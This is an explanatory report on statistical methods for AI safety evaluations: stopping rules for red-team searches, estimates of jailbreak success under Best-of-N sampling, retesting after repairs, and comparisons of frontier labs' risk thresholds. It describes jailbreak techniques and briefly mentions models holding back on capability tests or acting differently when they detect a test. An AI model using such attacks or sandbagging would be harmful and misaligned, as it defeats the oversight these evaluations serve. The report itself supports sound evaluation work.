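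Sequential tests let evaluators check the results as often as they like. Abraham Wald developed the classic version for quality control in the 1940s, and it is easiest to understand as a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the model's harm rate is below 1%. The payouts are set so that the bets are fair if the rate is 1% and lose money on average if it is higher. In either case, the chance of the gambler ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluators can therefore check the results after every trial and pass the model once the gambler has $20, with a false-pass rate of at most 5%.

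The size of the bet determines how a failure affects the test. If the gambler stakes everything on each trial being clean, each clean trial multiplies the money by 1/0.99, and it reaches $20 after 299 trials. The first failure wipes it out, so this bet is equivalent to the zero-failure plan. A more cautious gambler multiplies the money by 0.995/0.99 after each clean trial and loses half of it after a failure. Reaching $20 then takes 595 clean trials, but the gambler can recover from a failure with about 138 more. The cautious multiplier is the inverse of Kaur's ratio for a single trial, with rates of 1% and 0.5%.

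The same idea produces a confidence sequence, an interval that remains valid however often evaluators look at the results. They run a separate bet against every possible harm rate, and the interval consists of the rates against which the gambler has not yet reached $20. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a number of trials chosen in advance. *CELEUS* (2026) uses an always-valid interval to end an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, divide one permitted error among several rounds.

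These guarantees can come with little loss of statistical power. Khosravi and Huo found that at a single planned look halfway through a benchmark, their always-valid method confirmed about as many differences between models as the strongest conventional method.

An adaptive search deliberately targets weak spots, so its results can't estimate an average rate and have to be used to test a different kind of claim. Zhou and colleagues test two opposing claims. The first is that the system has no sizeable group of inputs on which it performs badly, and the second is that the auditor's search will find such a group. An auditor can refute the first claim early, sometimes with as few as 20 observations. But they prove that no always-valid test can usefully refute the second before the auditor has finished the planned search, because the next attempt might still succeed.

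A system can also pass because the auditor was weak. In simulations where the system had a built-in weakness, auditors who followed fixed sampling plans often missed it and passed the system.

### How optstop decides when to stop

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a free tool, optstop, that ends parts of an evaluation when further trials would add little. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that some evaluations now use hundreds of millions of tokens, so unnecessary repeats are expensive.

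The evaluator first puts the tasks in random order and divides them into groups, such as one model on one benchmark. As results arrive, the optstop tool estimates the success rate for each task and for the whole group. It also calculates a credible interval for each estimate, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability (97% by default) if the statistical model is right. The group estimate combines information across tasks while allowing some to be harder than others.

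The precision rule ends sampling when the interval is narrow enough:

> upper end − lower end < δ

In the main tests δ was 0.05, so the tool could stop once it had narrowed the success rate to a range of five percentage points.

The stabilisation rule is for intervals that narrow too slowly to reach the target. The tool fits a line to the most recent widths (15 by default) and stops if the line is almost flat and the narrowing isn't speeding up. If neither rule applies, the group runs all its planned trials.

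A third mechanism guards against missing rare successes. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with δ, so a target of five percentage points effectively becomes one. The tool also requires the line in the stabilisation rule to be five times flatter.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested optstop in nine settings, most with 200 tasks and ten tries per task. In the three settings with pass/fail scoring, GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted difficult mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark, and GPT-4o answered science questions from GPQA Diamond and general-knowledge questions from MMLU. In the other six, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote answers for WritingBench under three length limits, scored either in grades or on a continuous scale.

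Every evaluation ran to the end while optstop recorded when it would have stopped each one. Stopping then would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most. The reduction in trials was smallest where scores were in the middle of the range, and Pilditch expects a smaller reduction for evaluations that start with fewer tasks or repeats.

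### What optstop can contribute on rare dangerous behaviour

These results are good evidence that optstop saves work when measuring ordinary ability, but weak evidence about how it handles rare dangerous behaviour. None of the benchmarks measured harmful behaviour, and the lowest success rate was about 5%, so the guard for rates below 1% never activated. The stabilisation rule didn't end any of the nine runs. Pilditch tested it separately, but only with a flatness requirement 100 times looser than the default.

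Pilditch tested the guard on simulated data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the guard, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the true rate. With it, optstop continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. But in this experiment the guard switched on at estimates below 10%, while the default is 1%. With the default setting, the guard might not have prevented the stop at 120 trials, because the estimate of 2.7% was above 1%.

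The usual precision target, δ = 0.05, is also too loose for a claim about rare harm. By the formula for clean results, 69 clean trials are enough to put the rate below 5% with 97% confidence, but 349 are needed for the guard's target of 1% and about 35,000 for 0.01%. An evaluator who leaves δ at 0.05 could therefore get a narrow interval near zero long before running enough trials to have a real chance of finding a one-in-a-thousand failure.

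Lowering δ would solve only part of the problem. For pass/fail scores, the group model sets a floor of 0.25% on every task's success rate, so it can't support a claim of 0.01% no matter how many trials are run. In simulations, its 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time, and never when the true rate was exactly zero. Bayesian estimates don't depend on why sampling stopped, provided the statistical model is right, but that is a weaker guarantee than a fixed limit on false passes. Evaluators who need such a limit should fix the number of trials in advance or use an always-valid test.

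Stopping early on individual tasks carries a similar risk. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for the institute's Inspect testing software, suggests skipping the remaining repeats of a task after consistent results. That makes sense for a mathematics problem that a model always solves. But a jailbreak that works 2% of the time has a 90% chance of failing five times in a row, and the evaluators would then stop testing it.

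Optstop can still help indirectly. Pilditch suggests using the trials it saves to study rare events, where uncertainty matters most. If Optstop cut a 2,000-trial ability test by 80%, and the safeguard tests cost the same per trial, the evaluators could run 1,600 more attacks. If those attacks were independent and all failed, they would support an upper limit of about 0.2% on the attack success rate.

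## Deciding when to stop searching for attacks, and testing again after a repair

When every attempted attack fails, testers can put an upper limit on the success rate only for the kinds of attack they sampled. If 299 random attempts from eight attack families all fail, testers can conclude that such attempts rarely work, but they have learned nothing about a ninth family, which might succeed on almost every request.

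More trials make an estimate of a known failure's rate more precise, and evaluators can calculate in advance how many they need. They can't do this when searching for unknown weaknesses, because nobody knows how many there are and the next attempt might reveal one. Software testers have the same problem. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recalls a company that sold a fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of generated inputs, for use in the security certification of medical devices. The certification scheme set no minimum amount of fuzzing, so individual researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

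### Four rules for ending a search

Evaluators can avoid relying on experience alone by choosing a rule before the search begins.

| Rule | The search ends when | What evaluators can then say |
|---|---|---|
| Spent budget | The hours, attempts or money run out | This team found these attacks at this cost |
| Quiet stretch | A set amount of effort produces no new kind of success | These methods now rarely find anything new |
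| Matched effort | Testers have spent at least what the attacker in the claim could spend | An attacker with these means would need about this much effort |
| Forecast | Early results predict the success rate at the attacker's budget | This attack, repeated this often, would succeed about this often |

A fixed budget is the simplest rule, and nobody can manipulate it by choosing when to stop. But it may be too small for a well-defended model, such as the one that resisted the UK institute's experts for more than seven hours. The result also depends on the attack method. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on an open-weight OpenAI model, with the same budget for each. Human experts found 12 confirmed weaknesses, an earlier automated attack found 23, and the researchers'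 own program found 47.

Stopping after a quiet stretch can keep a team from wasting time, but it can also leave many weaknesses undiscovered, because the searchers may simply have run out of ideas. The program that Wei and colleagues built kept finding new weaknesses after the other methods had levelled off.

A long stretch without a discovery can also happen by chance. Suppose each attempt has a 0.3% chance of revealing a new kind of successful attack, and the search stops after 1,000 attempts without one. Any particular stretch of 1,000 attempts has only a 5% chance of revealing nothing new. But the count restarts after every discovery, so over 20 discoveries the chance of at least one such stretch is about 64%. The search would then stop even though the chance of finding a new kind had not fallen.

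*STADS* (2018), also by Böhme, describes a test of an image-processing library. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path through the program, yet it had found only about 78% of the paths it could reach. After 24 hours it had found about 98%, but it had found the latest one only 31 seconds earlier. A tester who relied on the time since the last discovery might have stopped at 12 hours but continued at 24, even though far fewer paths remained by then.

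When testers put in as much effort as the expected attacker, their results bear on the safety claim. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case where the attacker is a novice with less than $30,000. The testers are more skilled than the average novice and have at least the same resources, including other AI models and jailbreaks offered for sale. They earn bonuses for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer not to delay a release. For each tester, the developer plots the number of harmful requests answered against the time spent, which shows how much the safeguards slow an attacker down.

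The weakness of this rule is that a red team with one attacker's budget amounts to a single trial, while a deployed model faces many attackers. If each attacker has a 1% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, an equally able red team will miss it 99% of the time. But if 100 such attackers try independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 63%, and that person may publish it. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep searching after release, watch social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, and use cash rewards to attract outside testers. They call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that the approach is hard to justify when a few answers would be enough to cause serious harm.

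### Forecasting from repeated tries

Evaluators can forecast what would happen if an attacker repeated an attack more times than they can test. Best-of-N, which sends many variants of a request, is the usual test case for these forecasts. Evaluators might measure the results of 100 tries per request and use them to predict the results of 1,000.

For a single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially with the number of tries. The average over many requests shrinks more slowly, because the easy requests give way early and leave the hard ones. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that this average follows a power law if enough requests have very small success chances. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use such a law for their forecast:

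> share unbroken after N tries ≈ share unbroken after n tries × (n/N)^α

Evaluators estimate α from how often each request succeeded in the first n tries. If 60% of requests remain unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.3, about 30% would remain unbroken after 1,000 tries (0.6 × 0.1^0.3), so the attack success rate would rise from 40% to 70%.

Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than another attack on the first try but overtook it by the 15th. An evaluator who compared the two on a single try could therefore have dropped the more dangerous one.

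Forecasts that extrapolate further are less certain. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which proposed forecasting with a power law, underestimated the success rate for the models that turned out easier to break, the more dangerous direction for an error. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, ran the attack up to 10,000 times per request and found that the exponent (α in the formula above) keeps rising with the number of tries, so no fixed power law fits. Biroli's alternative formula, fitted to at most 100 random variants of each request, was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 in the share left unbroken, while the formula that Feng and colleagues use was off by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.

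Biroli also warns against small sets of requests. Once an attack has succeeded on nearly all of them, the rest of the curve depends on the hardest request, and the attack seems to speed up. With a larger set, this would happen later. The experiments covered only open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the success rates depended heavily on the judge. On one model, only 14% of the answers flagged by one judge were harmful according to a human check, compared with 79% for a stricter judge.

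Even an accurate forecast applies only to the attack, model, judge and type of request it was based on. A curve fitted to results from random misspellings does not help predict the success of an attack that splits the request over ten messages. Forecasts can save evaluators thousands of repeated tries, but evaluators still have to look for new kinds of attack.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of success

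The best clue to what testers have not yet found is the number of kinds they have found only once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses this number:

> chance that the next success is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / successes so far

If 200 successful attacks include 10 kinds that testers have seen only once, the chance that the next success is of a new kind is about 10/200, or 5%. Testers can expect to need about 20 more successes to find a new kind. If the 200 successes took 4,000 attempts, the chance that the next attempt finds a new kind is about 10/4,000, or 1 in 400.

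One in 20 of the successes so far was the only example of its kind, so the testers are still meeting unfamiliar attacks fairly often. If every kind had turned up many times, the next success would probably be familiar too. In the test of the image library, the estimate per input fell steadily, from about 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after 24, while the time since the last discovery fluctuated.

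With such small counts, the estimate is rough. If chance had produced 6 or 14 one-off kinds instead of 10, the estimate would have been 3% or 7%. It also depends on what counts as a kind. If evaluators treat every new wording as a kind, nearly all successes will be one-offs and the estimate will be close to 100%. If they count only the eight families, it may be zero. Before the search begins, they should therefore write down how they will sort successes.

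If no attack succeeds, the formula has no data to use. Böhme avoids this problem by counting every path through a program, including harmless ones. This works because the chance of finding any new path is an upper limit on the chance of finding a new error. Language models have no equally obvious unit to count.

The estimate also covers only what the searchers' own methods could find. Böhme limits it to attackers with similar or fewer resources than the searchers and no more efficient tools. For example, an Android fuzzer that cannot simulate a low battery will never find a flaw that appears only when the battery is low. Similarly, a red team that writes only in English could lower its estimate to 1% while a simple translation still defeated the filter.

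The formula assumes that attempts are random, but a good red team learns from its results. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates substantially understate the remaining risk when a fuzzer adapts. A tester might have to continue for orders of magnitude longer than the estimates suggest. But *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2026) found that the Good-Turing estimate overstated the risk because one input often reached several new pieces of code together. Testers who followed it would have wasted seven times as much time as with an improved estimate. Both results come from ordinary software. For adaptive red teams, understating the risk is the greater worry because it could end a search too early.

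### Automated attackers that lose their variety

Automated attackers can improve while trying a narrower range of attacks. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (November 2026) trained an attacker model and a defender model against each other in three separate runs. The attacker earned a reward only when an attack succeeded, and the defender learned to refuse the attacks that had worked. Tava measured the variety of attacks on the same request by how much their numerical representations differed.

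By round 12, the attackers had lost 37–39% of their original variety, while their first-try success rate against the original defender had risen from 0–4% to 58–85%. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals made up 14% of successful attacks early in training and 63% near the end.

An attacker like this could mislead evaluators who are deciding when to stop. It would mostly repeat the same method, so it would go long stretches without finding anything new and produce few one-off successes. The Good-Turing estimate would fall even if the model had as many weaknesses as before. Evaluators should therefore track the variety of attacks as well as their success. They can also restart the search with a different attacker or reward new methods. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, requiring variety kept the search from narrowing to a few templates.

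Tava's study is small. It used two open-weight models and only single-turn conversations, and it measured variety on 26 harmful requests. The attacks also grew longer during training, and among attacks of similar length, variety fell by only 28% to 32%. Tava did not run the planned test on held-out requests. Because the study used only one form of training, it also can't show whether training against a changing defender caused the loss.

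The study shows how hard it is to stick to a stopping rule. Tava had defined a reduction in variety as a loss of more than a quarter, with the whole confidence interval beyond that mark and the attacks still effective. None of the runs met this definition at the checks in rounds 4 and 8. Tava decided to end the training after round 12, partly to save money, when interim results already showed a large enough loss in all three runs. Tava acknowledges that the reported intervals may be too narrow, because they are not corrected for this decision or for the repeated checks.

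Since every stopping rule has a weakness, evaluators should combine them. They could put at least as much effort into each attack family as the attacker would, continue until the estimated chance of finding a new kind of attack falls below a set level, and stop in any case when a fixed budget runs out. If that happens before the other two conditions are met, they should report that the search was unfinished.

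### Testing a repair

After a repair, evaluators first rerun the attacks that worked before to check whether the known problems are fixed. They rerun this regression set after later changes to check whether the problems have returned. The set should also contain harmless requests, because a filter that blocked everything would pass a test made up only of attacks.

Passing the regression set is weak evidence of safety, since a repair can work only on the known attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) explains that models learn to refuse from far less data than they use to learn language and reasoning, so their refusals tend to fit the patterns in the refusal data. Filters can have the same problem. Simple fixes tested in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) stopped every attack from the known families but let through about 23% of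 attacks from held-out families.

Some defences do carry over to new attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that rejected 96% of attacks on average after training on only one attack family, plain harmful requests. That was about the same as after training on all three families in the study. Versions trained on only one of the other two families rejected 97% and 98%. An average can hide poor performance against one family, but the results show that a narrow repair can also work against attacks it wasn't trained on. Evaluators have to measure how well each repair carries over.

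Evaluators can test a repair with held-out attacks, set aside before the repair begins. They should hold back whole kinds of attack, because a random split would leave the engineers with near-copies of the held-out ones. This matters most with automated attackers. In Tava's study, the share of near-copies rose from less than 5% before training to between 13% and 21% by the end of training.

When evaluators hold attacks back, the engineers can't work directly on the weaknesses those attacks expose. Once the evaluators have used the attacks to check a repair, they should hand them over and find new ones for the next round. In the case that Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer doesn't train on the red team's attacks at all, except through the rapid patching that will also operate after release. This keeps the safeguards from fitting the red team's habits. To test the patching separately,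 the developer makes variations of a successful jailbreak and gives each to a different tester.

New testers help for a similar reason. The people who found the original attacks are good at looking for ways around the patch, but they may miss the same things again. A developer that uses an automated attacker to train its model needs a different attacker to test the model. OpenAI hardened GPT-5.6 with an automated attacker that, according to *GPT-Red* (2026), had less training on long conversations, images and other media, and jailbreaks for forbidden content. If the same attacker had tested the hardened model, it would probably have missed weaknesses in those areas.

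How much a repair lowers the risk depends on how many weaknesses remain. Even for ordinary software, nobody knows whether finding flaws eventually uses them up. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on software flaws, cites one study that found no clear depletion in mature software and another that found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. By one estimate in the review, other people rediscover only about 5.7% of the flaws that someone has found and kept secret each year. If the same were true of jailbreaks, attackers working independently would mostly find weaknesses that testers had not repaired.

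### The error across several rounds

A developer that repairs and tests again until its model passes gives an unsafe model several chances. Suppose each round has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe model. If the repairs don't make the model safe and the rounds are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of three rounds is:

> 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

Evaluators can hold the total chance of wrongly passing a model to 5% by dividing that 5% among the rounds, as they would among scheduled looks at a single test. With a 1% limit on the failure rate and three rounds, each round then needs 408 trials without a failure instead of 299. Each round must use new trials.

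This plan works only if evaluators know the maximum number of rounds in advance. If they don't, they can allow 2.5% in the first round and halve the allowance in each later round, which keeps the total below 5%. The first three rounds need 368, 437 and 505 clean trials, and each round after that needs about 69 more than the one before.

### One model through three rounds

In a hypothetical example, a company plans at most three rounds of testing for a chatbot that must not explain how to make explosives. The company wants to show that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts, drawn at random from a list of attack families, will produce a usable answer. To pass a round, the chatbot must withstand 408 new random attempts, every attack in the regression set and every held-out attack. Testers also make 4,000 attempts per round to find new kinds of attack, and the chatbot fails if any of them succeeds. The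 random attempts alone keep the chance of passing an unsafe model at or below 5% over the three rounds, and the other tests can't raise it because they only make passing harder.

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression set | None yet | 0 of 140 succeed | 0 of 200 succeed |
| Held-out attacks | None yet | 15 of 60 succeed | 0 of 50 succeed |
| New random attempts | 9 of 408 succeed | 1 of 408 succeeds | 0 of 408 succeed |
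| Search for new kinds | 200 of 4,000 succeed | 50 of 4,000 succeed | 0 of 4,000 succeed |

In round 1, the chatbot fails the random test. The search then finds 200 successful attacks of 30 kinds, including 10 kinds that appear only once. Attacks succeed more often in the search than in the random test because the testers choose the ones they consider most promising. The evaluators give the engineers 20 of the kinds (140 attacks) and keep the other 10 (60 attacks).

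The engineers retrain the filter, and in round 2 none of the 140 known attacks works. But 15 of the 60 held-out attacks still work, so the repair is better at blocking known attacks than held-out ones. One random attempt also succeeds, a rate of only 0.25%, but the plan allowed no failures.

New testers run the search in round 2 and find 50 successes of eight new kinds, four of which appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of an unseen kind has risen from 5% to 8% (4/50). The estimated chance that the next attempt will produce such a success has fallen from 0.25% to 0.1% (4/4,000), because successes have become rarer. The evaluators keep all 50 attacks for the next round.

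The engineers now receive the 60 attacks from the first held-out set and notice that most of the 15 successful ones spread a request over several messages. They replace the filter with one that reads whole conversations. When they run the regression set, three old attacks work again, because the new filter misses an encoding that the old one caught. They fix this before round 3 begins.

In round 3, a third team of testers finds nothing, and the chatbot passes every test. The company can say that a chatbot with a failure rate of 1% or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing in any of the three rounds. Any such certificate assumes that behaviour does not change once inspection ends, as Singh (2026) points out in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*.

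Two months after release, an outsider claims a reward for a jailbreak that hides the request in spreadsheet formulas, which no tester had tried. The engineers repair the filter, and the evaluators add the attack to the regression set and plan a fourth round. But the first three rounds have used up the 5% allowance for total error, so another round of 408 trials would raise the limit on the total error to 6.7%. If the company had halved the per-round allowance after each round from the start, it could have stayed below 5% with 574 clean trials in the fourth.

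## Setting the thresholds that trigger action

The company with the explosives chatbot had to settle on a limit of 1 in 100 before it could plan its trials. Statistics can show whether a model stays within a limit, but they can't determine what the limit should be. That depends on how much harm a test result implies outside the test, and on the consequences of reacting too early or too late.

### What a threshold can measure

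Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest quantity to check. Developers can estimate it before training starts, because each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) takes about six operations per token of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the 10²⁵ level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But training compute is a poor guide to danger. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, models completed much longer tasks when they could use more tokens, although their training compute hadn't changed. A compute threshold is most useful for deciding which models to test.

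A capability threshold describes something a model can do, or can help a person do. Evaluators check it with capability evaluations. The score is too low if elicitation is weak or the model holds back, and too high if the test leaves out the hardest part of the real task. For models that hold back, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) suggests either better elicitation or a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried.

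A model can also become more dangerous without becoming more capable. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, without any further training.

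An expected-harm threshold limits the damage that a release would add on average, for example in deaths or dollars per year. This type of threshold is the closest to what people care about and the hardest to check, since nobody can observe attacks that a release hasn't caused yet. Estimating the harm requires multiplying several uncertain numbers, so their errors multiply too. If three factors are each double their true values, the estimate is eight times too high.

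A company can also set a minimum strength for its safeguards, which testers can check with safeguard evaluations. Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers, an early set of filters for its models. A standard tied to an old product provides less protection as attackers learn. Anthropic also plans to improve its internal red team until the team is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined.

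### Alert thresholds and margins

Models improve between tests, so a developer that watches only for the capability threshold may discover months late that a model has crossed it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, uses alert thresholds to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The framework gives no formula for the margin, which it calls a safety buffer, but a simple one would be:

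> alert threshold = capability threshold − monthly gain × months until the next full assessment − measurement error

Suppose experts decide that a model becomes dangerous when it solves 60% of the tasks in a test. Scores have been rising by 3 points a month, the next full assessment is four months away, and the measurement error is 4 points. The alert threshold should then be 44%, which is 60% minus 12 points for expected progress and 4 for error. If progress doubles to 6 points a month, the company has to lower the alert threshold to 32% or run the full assessment every two months. Google's framework provides for both responses.

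Google may also move an alert threshold after a model has crossed it, if the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. Some alerts are false alarms, so doing this once or twice is reasonable. A company that did it every time would in effect have no alert threshold, and outsiders could notice only if it published both the old and new thresholds.

In April 2026, Google added a second kind of lower threshold, the Tracked Capability Level. It marks the point at which a lesser harm becomes a real risk, whereas an alert threshold signals that severe harm may be near. In biology, for example, it covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". For models that reach this level, Google scales its safeguards and approval process to the smaller risk.

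### "Shown to exceed" and "cannot rule out"

A threshold also needs a standard of proof. A developer can follow a "shown to exceed" rule and act once the evidence establishes that the model is above the threshold, or follow a "cannot rule out" rule and act unless the evidence establishes that the model is below it. If the developer uses a confidence interval, the first rule requires action when the whole interval is above the threshold, and the second requires action even when only the upper end is.

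The two rules can give different results when a test has few runs. Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of its ten runs of The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network. Those ten failures do not demonstrate that it can finish the attack, but at 95% confidence they are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). If the threshold were 10%, the model would trigger the second rule but not the first.

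The choice of rule also affects how well a developer tests. When someone has to show that the model exceeds the threshold, a short, badly run test favours the developer. When the developer has to show that it doesn't, the same test leads to expensive safeguards, so the developer has a reason to test well. The drawback of the second rule is that eventually nobody may be able to show that any model is below the threshold, which then no longer distinguishes between models. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes even the lower of the company's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

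Companies have often followed the more cautious rule. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold for biology, but treated the model as if it did. Google wrote "cannot rule out" into its Tracked Capability Level for models that might evade human control. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra met the higher of its two cyber thresholds.

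In trials of how much its models help people plan biological work, Anthropic set a threshold in advance at twice the unaided score. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times the unaided score, and those using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so 1.97 can't be distinguished from 2. Evaluators then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful, which could be due to a real decline, chance, or the model behaving differently because it detected the test.

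### The companies' current wording

The comparison by Anterola and colleagues, published in July 2026, used Google's framework from September 2025 and two versions of Anthropic's policy, the later one from April 2026. Google has a newer version from April 2026, and Anthropic has one from July, version 3.4, which it still listed as current on December 2. OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they remain the foundation of its approach when it published its Frontier Governance Framework in May.

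| | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add "expected harm at severe scale" | No threshold |
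| Biology | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a regulated or new one without human help | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Upper: replaces the scarce experts needed for novel weapons |
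| AI research | Equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Can replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress |

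The companies' lower biology thresholds are the most similar in wording, but they measure a model's extra help against different baselines. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, and Google with a world that has no generative AI. Anthropic's upper biology threshold uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. A fixed baseline keeps a model from being judged "safe" merely because a competitor has released something equally dangerous. Google gives up part of this protection later, because it may consider the abilities and weaker safeguards of other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

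Google's cyber, biology and research-acceleration thresholds are worded as they were in the version that Anterola and colleagues compared. Anthropic changed two of its thresholds, as its *Risk Report* (August 2026) also notes. Its upper biology threshold used to cover models that "significantly help" expert-backed teams make novel weapons. Anthropic said in the Opus 4.7 system card that this wording, read literally, described many existing models and didn't match the risk it had in mind. The new wording covers models that enable a well-resourced team to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

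The test for AI research is stricter too. Anthropic used to compare progress with the rate it would expect without AI's help. To cross the threshold now, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without significant AI help, measured over at least three generations of models. A continuation of the trend must also be likely to bring further acceleration, whereas previously a possibility was enough. Both changes make the thresholds harder to cross. That may be right, particularly in biology, where the old wording no longer distinguished between models. But a reader who sees "below the threshold" in two successive reports could easily miss that the threshold changed between them.

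The consequences of crossing a threshold differ as much as the wording. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches High, and during development for one that reaches Critical. Google requires a safety case for a model at a critical level. Anthropic ties its thresholds to recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone, and to a separate, more modest list of its own plans.

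### One test result under different policies

In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. On The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens per run, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber, added safeguards and started a trusted access programme. Anterola and colleagues conclude that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High. But Anthropic had dropped cyber from its thresholds in February, so the result required no action under its policy.

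Anthropic could still take precautions, but outsiders had no commitment to hold it to. Under Google's policy, the result alone wouldn't be decisive, because expected harm also depends on who attacks, how often, and how much damage they do.

The two scores don't reliably rank the models. If the models were equally able, a gap at least this large would arise about 17% of the time, and the UK institute had earlier reported 3 completions in 10 attempts for Mythos Preview. Neither OpenAI's threshold nor Anthropic's lack of one depends on which model is more able.

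### Expected harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check. For misuse, they start from expected harm, which they calculate separately for each kind of attack:

> expected harm = attacks per year × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per success

The harm due to AI is the total harm with AI minus the total without it. The estimate used for the total without AI is about $500 billion a year, from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti. The study reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and worldwide spending on cybersecurity. Its 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI received reports of only $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, but many victims never report a crime.

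They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to the compromise of a whole country's systems. Then they estimate how many attempts AI would add if anyone could use a model like Mythos Preview through a public API, and how often those extra attempts would succeed. Three of the ten show how the calculation works:

| Kind of attack | Attempts a year | Success rate | Damage per success | Harm without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Their success rate | Extra harm |
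|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 10% | $10,000 | $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 | 50% | $4 million | $100 billion | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 10% | $3 billion | $18 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $7 million |

The 60% in the ransomware row comes from 6 completions in 10 attempts at The Last Ones. The extra harm across all ten kinds of attack totals $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues then adjust this total for how the developer releases the model, multiplying the harm from each kind of attack by that kind's assumed exposure relative to a public API.

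| Release | Exposure relative to a public API | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| API with safety filters | 45% to 60% | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers only | 0.1% to 9% | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0% | Under $0.01 billion |

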